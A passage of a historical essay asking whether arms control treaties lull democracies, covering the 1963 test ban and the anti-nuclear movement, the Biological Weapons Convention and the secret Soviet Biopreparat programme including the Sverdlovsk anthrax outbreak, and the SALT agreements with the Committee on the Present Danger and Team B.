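| December 1962 | – | 61% |
| April 1963 | 24% | – |
| June 1963 | – | 48% |
| August 1963 | – | 44% |
| March 1964 | – | 47% |
| November 1964 | – | 57% |
| June 1965 | 34% | – |

Fear of war peaked in this series during the Berlin crisis of 1961. Around that time, 30 percent of people described a general dread when Gallup asked whether fear of nuclear war or fallout had affected their outlook. By April 1963, four months before the treaty, the share expecting a world war had already fallen by more than half. The outcome of the Cuban missile crisis seems to explain much of the drop. When NORC interviewed people in two Illinois communities at the end of the crisis, 45 percent said it had made war with Russia less likely and 28 percent said more likely.

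Two years after the treaty, more Americans expected a world war than had before it. Gallup did not ask about this in between, so fear may have dipped in late 1963 and risen again with the fighting in Vietnam. The polls span too many crises to isolate the treaty's effect.

Gallup asked Americans in June 1963 whether they thought a peaceful settlement was possible, and asked again from 15 to 20 August, starting ten days after the treaty was signed. The share who thought so fell from 48 to 44 percent, a change that could be chance, and was 47 percent the following March. This is hard to reconcile with the euphoria that the Joint Chiefs feared and that one senator saw in his mail. Most Americans seem to have liked the treaty without concluding that the Cold War was ending. People who wrote to senators or joined marches may have reacted more strongly.

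The polls also show that protest was only weakly connected to fear of war. In August 1959, when the movement was growing, only 19 percent of Americans expected a world war within five years. By June 1965 the movement had collapsed, though 34 percent expected one. If fear of war did not determine how many people protested, a treaty could have drawn people away from the marches without making them feel safer from war.

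### The people who had wanted clean milk

Fear of fallout fits the timing better. In 1959, when strontium was turning up in milk, the Saturday Evening Post ran a two-part feature called "Fallout: The Silent Killer". In Britain, four months before the treaty, The Spectator (1963) looked back on CND's origins and mentioned "great public anxiety about tests" among the circumstances that gave the campaign such a good case.

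The movement was therefore a coalition of people who mainly wanted to stop the fallout and people who wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. The treaty largely satisfied the first group. In *Nuclear Protest Movements*, Wittner writes that the campaign's fading after 1963 reflected its success "to a large extent", and that many activists felt free to return to private life. If parents who had joined SANE over strontium then left, they did so because the campaign had won what they wanted.

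This argument is stronger than it may seem to disarmers, who tend to treat every departure as a sign of delusion, but it doesn't apply to everyone who left. In The New York Review of Books, Stone called the treaty the outstanding example of a "theater of delusion". He thought that the SALT talks, which began in 1969, could and should have started in 1963. Someone who wanted those talks and left the movement because the treaty seemed to promise them had been falsely assured. No pollster appears to have asked former members why they left, so the size of each group is unknown.

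SANE's leaders may have made the problem worse by promoting the treaty so effectively. Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, proposed the speech in which Kennedy announced new test ban talks, and then organised a citizens' committee to win over the Senate. After spending the summer presenting the treaty as a great achievement, he was poorly placed to tell supporters that it had left most of the problem unsolved. *Resisting The Bomb* (Pearson, 1999), a review of Wittner's history of these years, quotes Wittner's verdict of "ambiguous victory".

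### The return of protest around 1980

The movement came back in two stages, the first of which began before NATO decided in December 1979 to put new missiles in Europe. *The Forgotten Years of the World Nuclear Disarmament Movement, 1975–78* (Wittner, 2003) reports that experienced activists returned to campaigning against nuclear weapons in the later 1970s, partly because the Vietnam War, which had been occupying them, had ended. The test ban was still in force and the superpowers were still negotiating, so treaties had not permanently reassured these activists.

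The general public rejoined the movement when the danger seemed to return. US–Soviet relations broke down, both sides prepared new missiles for Europe, and members of Ronald Reagan's administration talked loosely about nuclear war. In June 1982 nearly a million people attended a rally in New York. Many of them supported the "freeze", a proposal that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That autumn it won majorities in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot, and polls put national support at 70 percent or more. In the autumn of 1983 about five million people demonstrated around the world.

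The campaign against nuclear weapons in 1982 was larger than the one that had faded after 1963, even though nuclear tests were still underground. People could evidently become alarmed about weapons they could not see. Accidents and contamination at civilian nuclear plants had helped revive their fears. Any assurance the test ban gave did not stop people from protesting again once the news became frightening enough.

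The anti-nuclear movement revived after fifteen years, but it may have missed its best chances in the meantime. How much it missed depends on how much protest can achieve. Stone doubted that public opinion had produced even the limited test ban, but some of the officials involved disagreed. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling the main credit for moving the president towards the treaty. In 1967 Wiesner noted with surprise that the public showed little concern about the next big decision, on missile defences.

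The freeze campaign gives some idea of what lasting pressure might have achieved. The Senate rejected the freeze, and Reagan easily won re-election in 1984. But Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles his administration wanted, and Reagan proposed removing all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, partly to calm the protests there. His officials expected Moscow to refuse, but Mikhail Gorbachev eventually accepted, and the two leaders signed a treaty in December 1987. Wittner gives the movement most of the credit. That is probably too much, since the deal also needed a Soviet leader willing to take it, but the protesters still got more than their governments first intended to give.

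Protest declined again after that treaty, and fell sharply once the Cold War ended. Wittner again blames complacency and exhaustion, but this time people had more reason to relax. The world's stock of nuclear weapons fell from a peak of around 70,000 to fewer than 15,000 by 2017.

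## The biological weapons ban and the secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons, unlike the test ban, which let both superpowers go on testing underground. But the convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it until the country collapsed. If hawks are right that treaties lull democracies into a false sense of security, the effect should be visible in this case.

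### A total ban without inspectors

Parties to the convention promise not to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins, except in types and quantities they can justify for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also had to get rid of what they already held. Ingersoll's State Department memorandum, *United States Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention*, gives the American deadline for this as 26 December 1975, nine months after the treaty took effect.

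The exception for peaceful purposes makes violations hard to identify. A laboratory needs live anthrax to test a vaccine, and it could use the same anthrax to develop a weapon. Wright (1990) points out in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race* that American policy allowed research into offensive uses of germs if defence required it, so whether the work was legitimate depended on its motive. The treaty has no system for checking compliance, including motives. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

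The United States could accept this because it had already given up biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them unconditionally in November 1969 and added toxins the following February. Protests over chemical weapons in Vietnam and a nerve gas accident in Utah had turned Congress against both chemical and biological weapons, and a Senate committee had voted to cut all $16 million for offensive research.

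American officials also doubted that biological weapons would be much use in war. Some worried more that such cheap weapons would help weaker countries. Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, argued in 1969 that their spread would reduce American power, which rested on expensive nuclear and conventional forces. On this reasoning, a treaty that discouraged other countries from acquiring them was worth having even if the Soviet Union cheated, because it would gain little by doing so. Inspections must have seemed hardly worth another dispute like the one that had prevented a complete test ban.

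The Soviet bloc and many non-aligned countries wanted a stronger treaty that also covered chemical weapons, while Britain and the United States preferred to deal with biological weapons first. The Soviet Union dropped its demand in the spring of 1971. A joint treaty would probably have stalled over inspections. The United States made no chemical weapons between 1969 and December 1987, so the narrower treaty did not start a rush into chemical arms. A supporter of disarmament could still call the result substitution, since governments banned the weapons they valued least and took until 1993 to conclude a chemical treaty.

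### How Biopreparat began

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), Soviet leaders decided sometime between 1969 and 1971 to start a much larger programme based on genetic engineering. A top-secret order of 1971 created Biopreparat, the programme's civilian arm. One branch, code-named Ferment, dealt with weapons against people, and another, Ekology, dealt with weapons against animals and crops.

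The programme's main scientific advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology was far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. He supposedly said that the party would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas concedes that the quotation may be apocryphal. Ovchinnikov's military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing germ weapons programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless.

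Soviet leaders took the decision before they signed the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused it. But the treaty did make the programme more secret. Because the work was about to become illegal, officials classified it more highly than nuclear weapons, and very few people even on the General Staff knew about it.

*The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls the programme by far the largest and most sophisticated any country has undertaken. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. No reliable count of the programme's staff has emerged from the Russian archives, which are closed.

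Soviet officials also seem to have believed, or found it useful to say, that the Americans were cheating. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured an American germ warfare laboratory that was becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Biopreparat's scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who interviewed many of these scientists for a history of the programme, think this false belief may have led to a massive expansion of anthrax production.

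So the absence of inspections may have harmed Soviet judgement more than American judgement. If Soviet inspectors had been free to visit any American laboratory, Smirnov's opponents would have had a better argument. They might still have lost, though, because Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the Americans had stopped and did not pass this on, since an American threat helped to win funding.

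### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 maintenance workers at a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, failed to replace a filter on a vent. Anthrax spores escaped and drifted over the southern part of the city. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat.

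A Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident that October. The CIA heard from another émigré that 40 to 60 people had died, but it thought the evidence was too weak to attribute the deaths to a weapons store. By early 1980 it had changed its mind and called the evidence circumstantial but "compelling". The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, from March 1980, found a high probability that the plant still had an active weapons programme. The State Department agreed that weapons stocks were involved but dissented because it saw too little evidence of current production.

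Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, was not convinced either. The CIA had asked him to review the evidence, much of which was second-hand. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present autopsy data in the United States, and said the meat story was "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax. He told the Senate much the same in 1989.

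The secret programme began to be exposed in March 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist, defected. British and American intelligence officers questioned him at length. A later account by Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, showed that even the Reagan administration's accusations had been too mild. In February 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, privately told George H. W. Bush that the Americans had been right about the accident and the treaty violation. He said so publicly in May.

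Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk that June. Autopsy slides showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, and the team's map placed most of them in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. The team concluded in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that the plant was the source. Meselson still thought less than a gram might have escaped, an amount that could have come from permitted defensive research. American weapons experts thought the release was more likely pounds, and Alibek said the plant had been making anthrax on an industrial scale.

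Zilinskas writes that since Vladimir Putin became president, senior Russian officials have gone back to claiming that the Soviet programme was purely defensive, despite Yeltsin's admission.

### Deception and lulling

In deception, the other party hides its conduct or lies about it. Lulling can happen even when every party keeps its word, as some disarmers think it did after 1963. The two can occur together, because a government that has stopped looking is easier to deceive. Inspections and better intelligence help against deception, while lulling calls for safeguards or plain statements about an agreement's limits. The same distinction applies to promises about AI that nobody can check.

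Deception caused most of the convention's problems. The Soviet Union had hidden its germ weapons for decades before the treaty, apart from a marshal's careless boast in 1938. Meselson had campaigned for the ban and may have wanted to believe that it was working, but he also had ordinary scientific reasons to doubt the intelligence agencies' claims about Sverdlovsk. The same agencies had accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and that charge turned out to be unsupported. He agreed that Sverdlovsk needed a thorough investigation, and he abandoned the tainted-meat explanation after seeing the slides.

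It is less clear how closely the intelligence agencies were watching. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* says that until the autumn of 1979 Western analysts "had completely missed any clue" that the Soviet Union was making material for biological weapons. Yet the March 1980 assessment says the Sverdlovsk plant had "long been suspected" of weapons research. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) says the United States had monitored the Soviet programme for decades and had seen no reduction after the treaty took effect. That was a public booklet from an administration building a case against Moscow, so the secret assessment is better evidence. The analysts seem to have suspected the plant without knowing how much it was producing or how large Biopreparat was.

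One detail does fit the hawks' argument. After the newspaper reports appeared, American analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted messages that they had held since the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the plant, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. Faith in the treaty may have lulled the Americans into making germ weapons a low priority. But American officials had thought little of these weapons since before the treaty, and analysts were also busy counting Soviet missiles.

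American officials responded once they noticed the problem. The Carter administration asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980. In *Congressional Consultations on BW Convention Compliance Question*, Earle reports that the congressional leaders he briefed were calm but considered the matter serious, and that one urged that allies take the lead. According to a 1986 memorandum, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979*, the United States had made numerous formal protests, which the Soviets had until recently refused to discuss. The diplomacy achieved little for twelve years because the United States had no right to send inspectors.

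### Why defensive research fell

If the treaty lulled the United States, research on defence against germ weapons should have fallen after 1972.

Wright finds that funding for research on chemical weapons and biological defence kept declining after 1969 and in 1975 reached its lowest point since the Second World War. Half of that six-year decline came before anyone had signed the treaty. Some of it came from ending offensive work, and Wright's figures combine the chemical and biological programmes, so they do not show how far funding for biological defence alone fell. Congress had begun cutting because of Vietnam and the nerve gas accident, not because it trusted the Soviet Union.

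The treaty may have helped to keep funding down between 1972 and 1975. But funding was lowest in 1975, the year the ban took effect, when any lulling effect should only have been starting. In the 1980s spending rose quickly. The biologist George Wald, who opposed the increase, wrote in *Are We Gearing up for Biological Warfare?* that Pentagon funding for biological warfare research had grown fivefold between 1981 and 1987. The administration was increasing military spending generally, and it could justify this money by citing the Sverdlovsk reports and new fears about genetic engineering. The treaty was still in force, and no defector had yet confirmed that the Soviets were breaking it.

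The United States would probably have spent far more on vaccines and detectors in the late 1970s if it had known about Biopreparat, but that shows the harm done by the Soviet deception rather than by the treaty. The Americans had already given up their own weapons in 1969, before the treaty, and without it they would still have known very little about the Soviet ones.

### The ban as a norm, and the search for verification

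Defenders of the convention judge it by how few countries have acquired biological weapons. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on its meetings for two decades, writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that these weapons did not spread the way many commentators had feared, and he credits the treaty with a major part in this. Swyter wanted American renunciation to limit the spread of these weapons too, and that benefit does not depend on Soviet compliance.

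The argument has the same weakness as claims that the Kellogg–Briand Pact reduced conquest. Most governments may have avoided germ weapons because they found them unreliable. Still, the ban gave the United States a legal basis for its protests. It also gave Yeltsin an existing commitment to reaffirm, and in April 1992 he issued a decree promising that Russia would comply. Even the later denials suggest that Russian officials believe no government can admit to having these weapons.

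In the 1990s governments negotiated a legally binding protocol to add the missing checks. The talks stopped in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that its inspections would catch few cheats and could expose legitimate secrets. The first objection has some merit, because a cheat who passes a weak inspection may look more innocent than one who was never inspected. But Meselson's team largely settled the Sverdlovsk question in two visits, so a right to investigate suspicious outbreaks would have been useful in 1979 even if routine inspections had missed the plant.

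The parties did not put verification back on the agenda until 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification as one of seven subjects. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft, either formally or in private meetings. American delegates had questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, and Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft at recent sessions. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), export controls on biological materials and technology also remained deeply contested.

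The draft would create one body to advise on science and another to promote cooperation. It proposes a further working group on verification, so even full agreement would lead only to more talks about inspections. A sceptic could see the two new bodies as a way for governments to say they had strengthened the treaty while putting off inspections, though nothing since 2001 suggests that they would otherwise have agreed on them. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, called the new bodies a first step towards a more solid institution and warned that the whole process could implode without a deal.

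The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the convention had helped prevent a catastrophe for more than fifty years but still provided no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). The delegates had five days to finish a report, and any one of them could block it.

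## Détente, SALT and the Committee on the Present Danger

The ban on biological weapons was a minor part of the arms control of 1972. On 26 May, Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the two SALT I agreements, the first limits on the missiles their countries had aimed at each other. SALT became the centrepiece of détente, the easing of US–Soviet tension from the late 1960s to the late 1970s. By 1976 a well-connected group of Americans was warning that their fellow citizens no longer saw the danger the country was in.

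### Launchers and warheads

One of the agreements, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, restricted defences against missiles. It allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors at each, far too few to protect a whole country, and in 1974 the two governments agreed to reduce the limit to one site. The restrictions were based on the idea that a country able to shield its cities might be tempted to strike first, or that its rival would fear this.

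The Interim Agreement, one of the two SALT I agreements, froze the number of missile launchers until October 1977. The United States had 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union could have about 1,600 on land and 740 on submarines, or up to 950 on submarines if it gave up older weapons.

The freeze did not cover bombers, missile accuracy or the number of warheads per missile. A missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) carries several warheads that can hit separate targets, so the number of launchers is a poor measure of how much a country can destroy. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the agreements as Nixon's national security adviser, defended them before the Senate in September 1974 as secretary of state. In *Detente With the Soviet Union*, he said that "No American program was abandoned or curtailed,"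 and he expected the American lead in missile warheads to grow while the freeze lasted. He meant to reassure hawks, but supporters of disarmament could have cited the same words to criticize the agreements.

The growth in warheads began before SALT I. A former science adviser to Eisenhower, writing in The New York Review of Books shortly before SALT II was signed, recalled that the Pentagon had authorised MIRVs in 1964 and deployed the first in June 1970. It had justified them mainly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The 1972 treaty all but abolished those defences, but the United States kept adding MIRVs. This weakens the case for SALT more than if the treaty had only shifted competition to weapons it did not limit, because it had removed the main official reason for MIRVs.

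A limit on MIRVs might have been possible before either side had working ones. An American agency proposed a moratorium on tests in 1969, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly refused. In 1970 the Americans offered Moscow two packages, one that included limits on MIRVs and one that reduced missile numbers, and the Soviets wanted neither. SALT I could have replaced a stronger agreement only if both governments had been willing to sign one, and there is little evidence that they were.

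### A warning from inside the talks

William Van Cleave, a political scientist who had advised the American delegation, told a Senate committee in July 1972 that he could not recommend the agreements. Most of his objections concerned their terms. He argued in *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems* (1972) that the United States had given up the best ways of protecting its land-based missiles while letting the Soviet force grow. This argument did not depend on any view about the public mood.

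He also disputed the administration's forecast of what the Soviets would have built without a deal. Officials now predicted 1,000 more land-based missiles and a fleet of more than 90 modern missile submarines within five years. SALT I allowed 62 of these submarines, so on that forecast it prevented at least 28. But Van Cleave noted that the Pentagon's earlier reports implied a fleet of only 66 to 69, in which case it prevented four to seven. Kissinger pointed to the actual pace of construction, about 200 land-based missiles and eight submarines a year, but Van Cleave replied that the Pentagon had already seen work on the land-based missiles slowing down. The dispute illustrates Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's problem of measuring a treaty's depth.

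Van Cleave feared complacency. He thought the Soviets would probably do a lot under the agreements and the Americans comparatively little, which could leave the United States worse off in 1977 than if it had signed nothing. He urged senators who planned to vote for the agreements to say "Yes, but" and to fund new weapons. The Pentagon had already made its support conditional on a new bomber, a new missile submarine and vigorous research, much as the Joint Chiefs had demanded safeguards in 1963.

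Nixon had also worried about symbolic agreements. Van Cleave quoted his 1971 warning that if SALT produced "only a token agreement, it could be counterproductive", since there would be no reason to expect a better one to follow. The Senate still approved the treaty, and Congress adopted an amendment by Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, urging the president to seek equal numbers in the next agreement.

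### What SALT II added

Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It gave both sides the same ceiling, as Jackson had wanted, and began to limit MIRVs.

| | SALT I (1972) | SALT II (1979) |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers | Frozen, at a higher level for the Soviet Union | Equal ceiling of 2,250, bombers included |
| Bombers | No limit | Counted under the ceiling |
| Multiple warheads | No limit | At most 820 land-based missiles with MIRVs; caps on warheads per missile |
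| New land-based missiles | Allowed within the freeze | One new type for each side |
| Accuracy | No limit | No limit |
| Missile defences | Two sites each, later one | Not covered |

A short-term protocol also restricted cruise missiles, and the Soviets promised separately to build no more than 30 of their Backfire bombers a year.

Kissinger, by then out of office, described the treaty's effects in testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The SALT II Treaty* (1979). He said the Soviet Union would have to scrap about 250 missiles and bombers and would have roughly 100 fewer land-based MIRV missiles than it had probably planned. But the number of warheads on its land-based missiles would rise from 3,200 to more than 6,000. Kissinger thought the reduction in launchers was irrelevant to the American problem because the danger came from warheads.

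Alva Myrdal, who had represented Sweden at the Geneva disarmament talks for more than a decade, argued in her 1976 book *The Game of Disarmament* that the superpowers were institutionalising the arms race rather than limiting it. They set ceilings high enough for the programmes they already had, which made continued competition look like restraint. In August 1977, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Scientists' Declaration on the Nuclear Arms Race* likewise held that responsibility for the race was "unmistakably shared". In March 1979, three senators who favoured disarmament, George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire, warned Carter that they might vote against SALT II because it did so little.

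Myrdal was right about offensive weapons. Her criticism fits missile defence much less well, since both governments gave up a race they had already begun. Her criticism also doesn't show that SALT made the build-up larger. Without the ceilings, the Soviets might have added both launchers and warheads.

### The Committee on the Present Danger

The first Committee on the Present Danger dates from 1950, when it campaigned to triple American defence spending, according to The New York Sun's *Committee on Present Danger Is Being Revived*. A new group took the name in 1976. It held meetings from March of that year and was officially founded on 19 October, according to its records listed by the Online Archive of California. It went public on 11 November, nine days after Carter won the presidential election.

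The Committee's best-known figures were Democrats who had served in earlier administrations. Eugene Rostow, a Yale law professor, had been a senior State Department official under Lyndon Johnson. Paul Nitze had been deputy defence secretary and then a SALT I negotiator, and had left the SALT II talks in 1974. In *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism*, he treated arms talks and American weapons programmes as a single problem because a new family of Soviet missiles was about to enter service.

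The Committee's founding statement, "Common Sense and the Common Danger", said that the main threat to the United States and to world peace was the Soviet drive for dominance, backed by an unparalleled military build-up. It said that Americans and their allies had become less aware of the danger, partly because the threats were now subtler, and called for higher defence spending. It warned that if the United States continued to drift, its alliances would weaken and it could find itself "isolated in a hostile world", repeatedly choosing between war and giving in.

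The founders of the Committee on the Present Danger wrote that time, weariness and the Vietnam War had weakened the old bipartisan agreement on foreign policy. Those causes would have existed even without SALT, so the founders' claim about false assurance is not mainly about treaties.

Rostow made the case in more detail to the Senate Budget Committee on 1 March 1978. Rostow (1978) said that four things had changed for the worse since SALT I: the Soviets had put MIRVs on their missiles, made some missiles mobile, developed anti-satellite weapons, and built up civil defence. He compared the government's "strange mood" to that of the 1930s, when Britain and the United States hesitated until it was too late to prevent war.

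Most of Rostow's list concerned things that SALT I had not limited, so it supports a complaint about displacement or overly narrow terms. Only the remark about mood concerns lulling. Even there, he and Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, disagreed over whether it was enough to keep the balance from getting worse, as Brown thought, or whether the country had to regain lost ground. Brown was hardly complacent about Moscow. "When we build, they build," he said. "When we cut, they build."

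Critics of détente also blamed the word itself. To Americans it suggested that the contest with the Soviet Union was winding down, while Soviet leaders spoke of "peaceful coexistence" and openly continued to support revolutions abroad. Correll (2013), in *The Decade of Détente*, reports that Joseph Luns, the secretary general of NATO, said détente had weakened the alliance's resolve to maintain an effective defence, and that this may have been one of Moscow's aims. Luns was well placed to know the mood of European governments, though he also had an interest in larger defence budgets.

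In the United States, the word "détente" soon lost its appeal. Gerald Ford announced in 1976, while fighting for his party's nomination, that he no longer used it, although his policy stayed the same. He probably would have kept the word if voters had still found it reassuring.

### Team B

While the Committee was organising, George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let outside experts challenge the government's secret estimates of Soviet forces. One panel, known as Team B and led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet aims. *Recommendations of Team 'B'*, by Pipes, Van Cleave and colleagues, also lists General Daniel Graham as a member, and Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz as advisers. The Committee had been meeting since March 1976 and Team B's report dates from that December, although the New York Review of Books said in 1980 that Nitze and other members of Team B had organised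 the Committee. The Committee and Team B drew on the same circle of people, who already held these views.

In the excerpts printed in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), Team B charged that the CIA assumed Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. American officials saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so they assumed Soviet missiles were meant as a deterrent. Pipes and his colleagues believed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win such a war. They saw détente as a Soviet strategy for weakening the West without fighting, and argued that SALT had not moderated the military build-up that accompanied it.

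Team B's report makes one specific allegation of lulling, that intelligence officers sometimes seemed inclined to play down the build-up because of what it implied for détente and the SALT talks. The panel conceded that it could not show anyone had deliberately slanted a judgement. Senator Jake Garn's *The Suppression by the U.S. Government of Information Concerning Soviet SALT Violations* (1979) went further and accused the government of hiding Soviet cheating. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, had made similar charges about SALT I in 1977. The State Department responded with a paper, approved by the CIA and the Pentagon, that found only minor violations by both sides, which had since been corrected.

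A wish to protect the SALT talks may have worsened the errors in American estimates of Soviet forces, as Team B alleged, but it cannot have started them. By Team B's own account, the estimates had been wrong since the early 1960s, and analysts made their biggest mistake before the talks began. In 1965 Robert McNamara saw no sign that the Soviets wanted a nuclear force as large as the American one, but within five years they had more land-based missiles than the United States.

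The government did not keep quiet about the build-up either. In January 1977 Bush sent out a new estimate, in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence*, that presented two views. Some analysts held that Moscow thought it could achieve the means to win a nuclear war, while others held that it wanted advantages but did not realistically expect to get that far. Both groups agreed that Soviet programmes had "grown at a more or less steady pace for two decades" and would continue to grow. The New York Review of Books therefore oversimplifies when it says that Bush adopted Team B's findings as the official estimate. In February, CIA staff were still asking, in the draft of *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), whether to discard the Team B report or treat it as a "useful but unsteady step in the right direction".

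Steady growth supports the hawks' claim that SALT did not slow the Soviet Union down, but it also means that Moscow did not speed up to take advantage of a less vigilant United States.

### What the Soviets were spending

In October 1976 the CIA announced that it had raised its estimate of defence's share of Soviet national output from 6–8 percent to 11–13 percent. Newspapers reported that the agency had doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending, and many politicians concluded that the military effort itself had doubled. According to a critique of Team B published in The New York Review of Books in November 1980, most members of Congress believed this.

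They had misread the revision. The CIA had found that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than it had thought. If a tank costs twice as much to build as analysts had assumed, tanks take up twice the share of the economy, but the number of tanks is unchanged. The agency estimated that Soviet military activity grew about 3 percent a year in the 1970s, or roughly 30 percent over nine years.

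Another popular figure, that Moscow was outspending Washington by 50 percent, came from pricing the Soviet forces at American rates. The CIA priced 4.4 million Soviet servicemen, mostly conscripts, at the pay of American volunteers, which was about five times as high. This is a reasonable way to compare the size of two armies, but it exaggerates what the Soviet forces cost Moscow.

Later evidence mostly favoured the sceptics. In 1983 the CIA reported that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1976 and that weapons purchases had hardly grown. Team B had expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's annual estimates from 1974 to 1986 had consistently overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. The CIA was therefore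 already overestimating Soviet modernisation when Team B set out to correct its underestimates.

Some later evidence, however, supports the hawks. Mikhail Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that his predecessors had sought military supremacy over any possible opponent, and that military spending had in some years reached 25 to 30 percent of national output. Team B seems to have judged how much Soviet leaders were willing to sacrifice more accurately than what they got for it. The former Eisenhower adviser accused the alarmists of two decades of exaggeration. In 1957 a secret panel that included Nitze had warned that the Soviet Union could have up to 150 intercontinental missiles by 1959, but it had at most half a dozen even at the end of 1960. But the adviser admitted that American intelligence had badly underestimated the build-up of the late 1960s.

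### Kissinger's two answers

In his 1974 statement, Kissinger granted that democracies tend to relax when dangers seem to recede and that people come to see military strength as incompatible with lower tension. He called this "primarily a question of leadership" and repeated his argument from the SALT I briefing that a country should not need tension to keep up its defences.

Kissinger also described two texts that would now count as declaratory commitments. In 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev had signed a statement of principles that renounced attempts to gain unilateral advantage from tension, and a second text, on preventing nuclear war, followed in 1973. Kissinger said that neither was a legal contract and that he had never meant to rely on Soviet compliance. He regarded them as a yardstick, and said Moscow would violate them "only to its cost". The year after he said this, Soviet-backed Cuban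 troops went into Angola. The intervention eventually hurt Moscow, because it and later ones did much to destroy American support for détente, but the prospect of such harm had not restrained Soviet policy.

Kissinger had once asked what anyone could do with strategic superiority, but by July 1979 he sounded more like his critics. A selection of documents by the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) describes how he came to believe that American superiority had been valuable and that a Soviet lead would be dangerous. He told the Senate that SALT would become "a soporific, a form of escapism" unless senators considered the wider military balance. He would support the treaty only if Congress first authorised a larger defence programme and began to pay for it.

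Yet he said the American position was "not the result of SALT." He attributed it to the strategic doctrine of the 1960s, the domestic fight over Vietnam, and Carter's decisions to cancel or delay new weapons, all of which, he argued, were choices the Americans had made on their own. This explanation spared his own record, since he had negotiated the first agreement and much of the second. But it matches what the Committee's founders, who had no reason to protect him, had written about Vietnam and weariness.

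His two answers are compatible, because if complacency is a failure of leadership, a senator can reasonably ask for proof of leadership before voting for a treaty. The condition also let opponents use SALT II as a reason to buy arms.

### SALT II in the Senate

The treaty needed 67 Senate votes, and its supporters made modest claims for it. Malcolm Toon, the ambassador to Moscow, told the Foreign Relations Committee that it was a useful first step, but that ratifying it would not bring a new era of cooperation and rejecting it would not bring Armageddon. He had withheld his support until intelligence officials assured him that the United States could still detect any militarily important cheating after losing its listening posts in Iran.

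To win over doubtful senators, Carter approved a large new land-based missile, the MX, shortly before he signed the treaty, and in December 1979 he promised several years of real growth in defence spending. By then, other events had made ratification harder. In late summer his administration had announced the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba, which turned out to have been there for years. In November Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The Foreign Relations Committee endorsed the treaty that month by only nine votes to six, and most members of the Armed Services Committee backed a report against it.

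The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan at the end of December, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off its debate. Correll calls this a withdrawal, though formally it was a request for delay. The Senate never voted on the treaty. Both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986, even though Ronald Reagan had campaigned against it.

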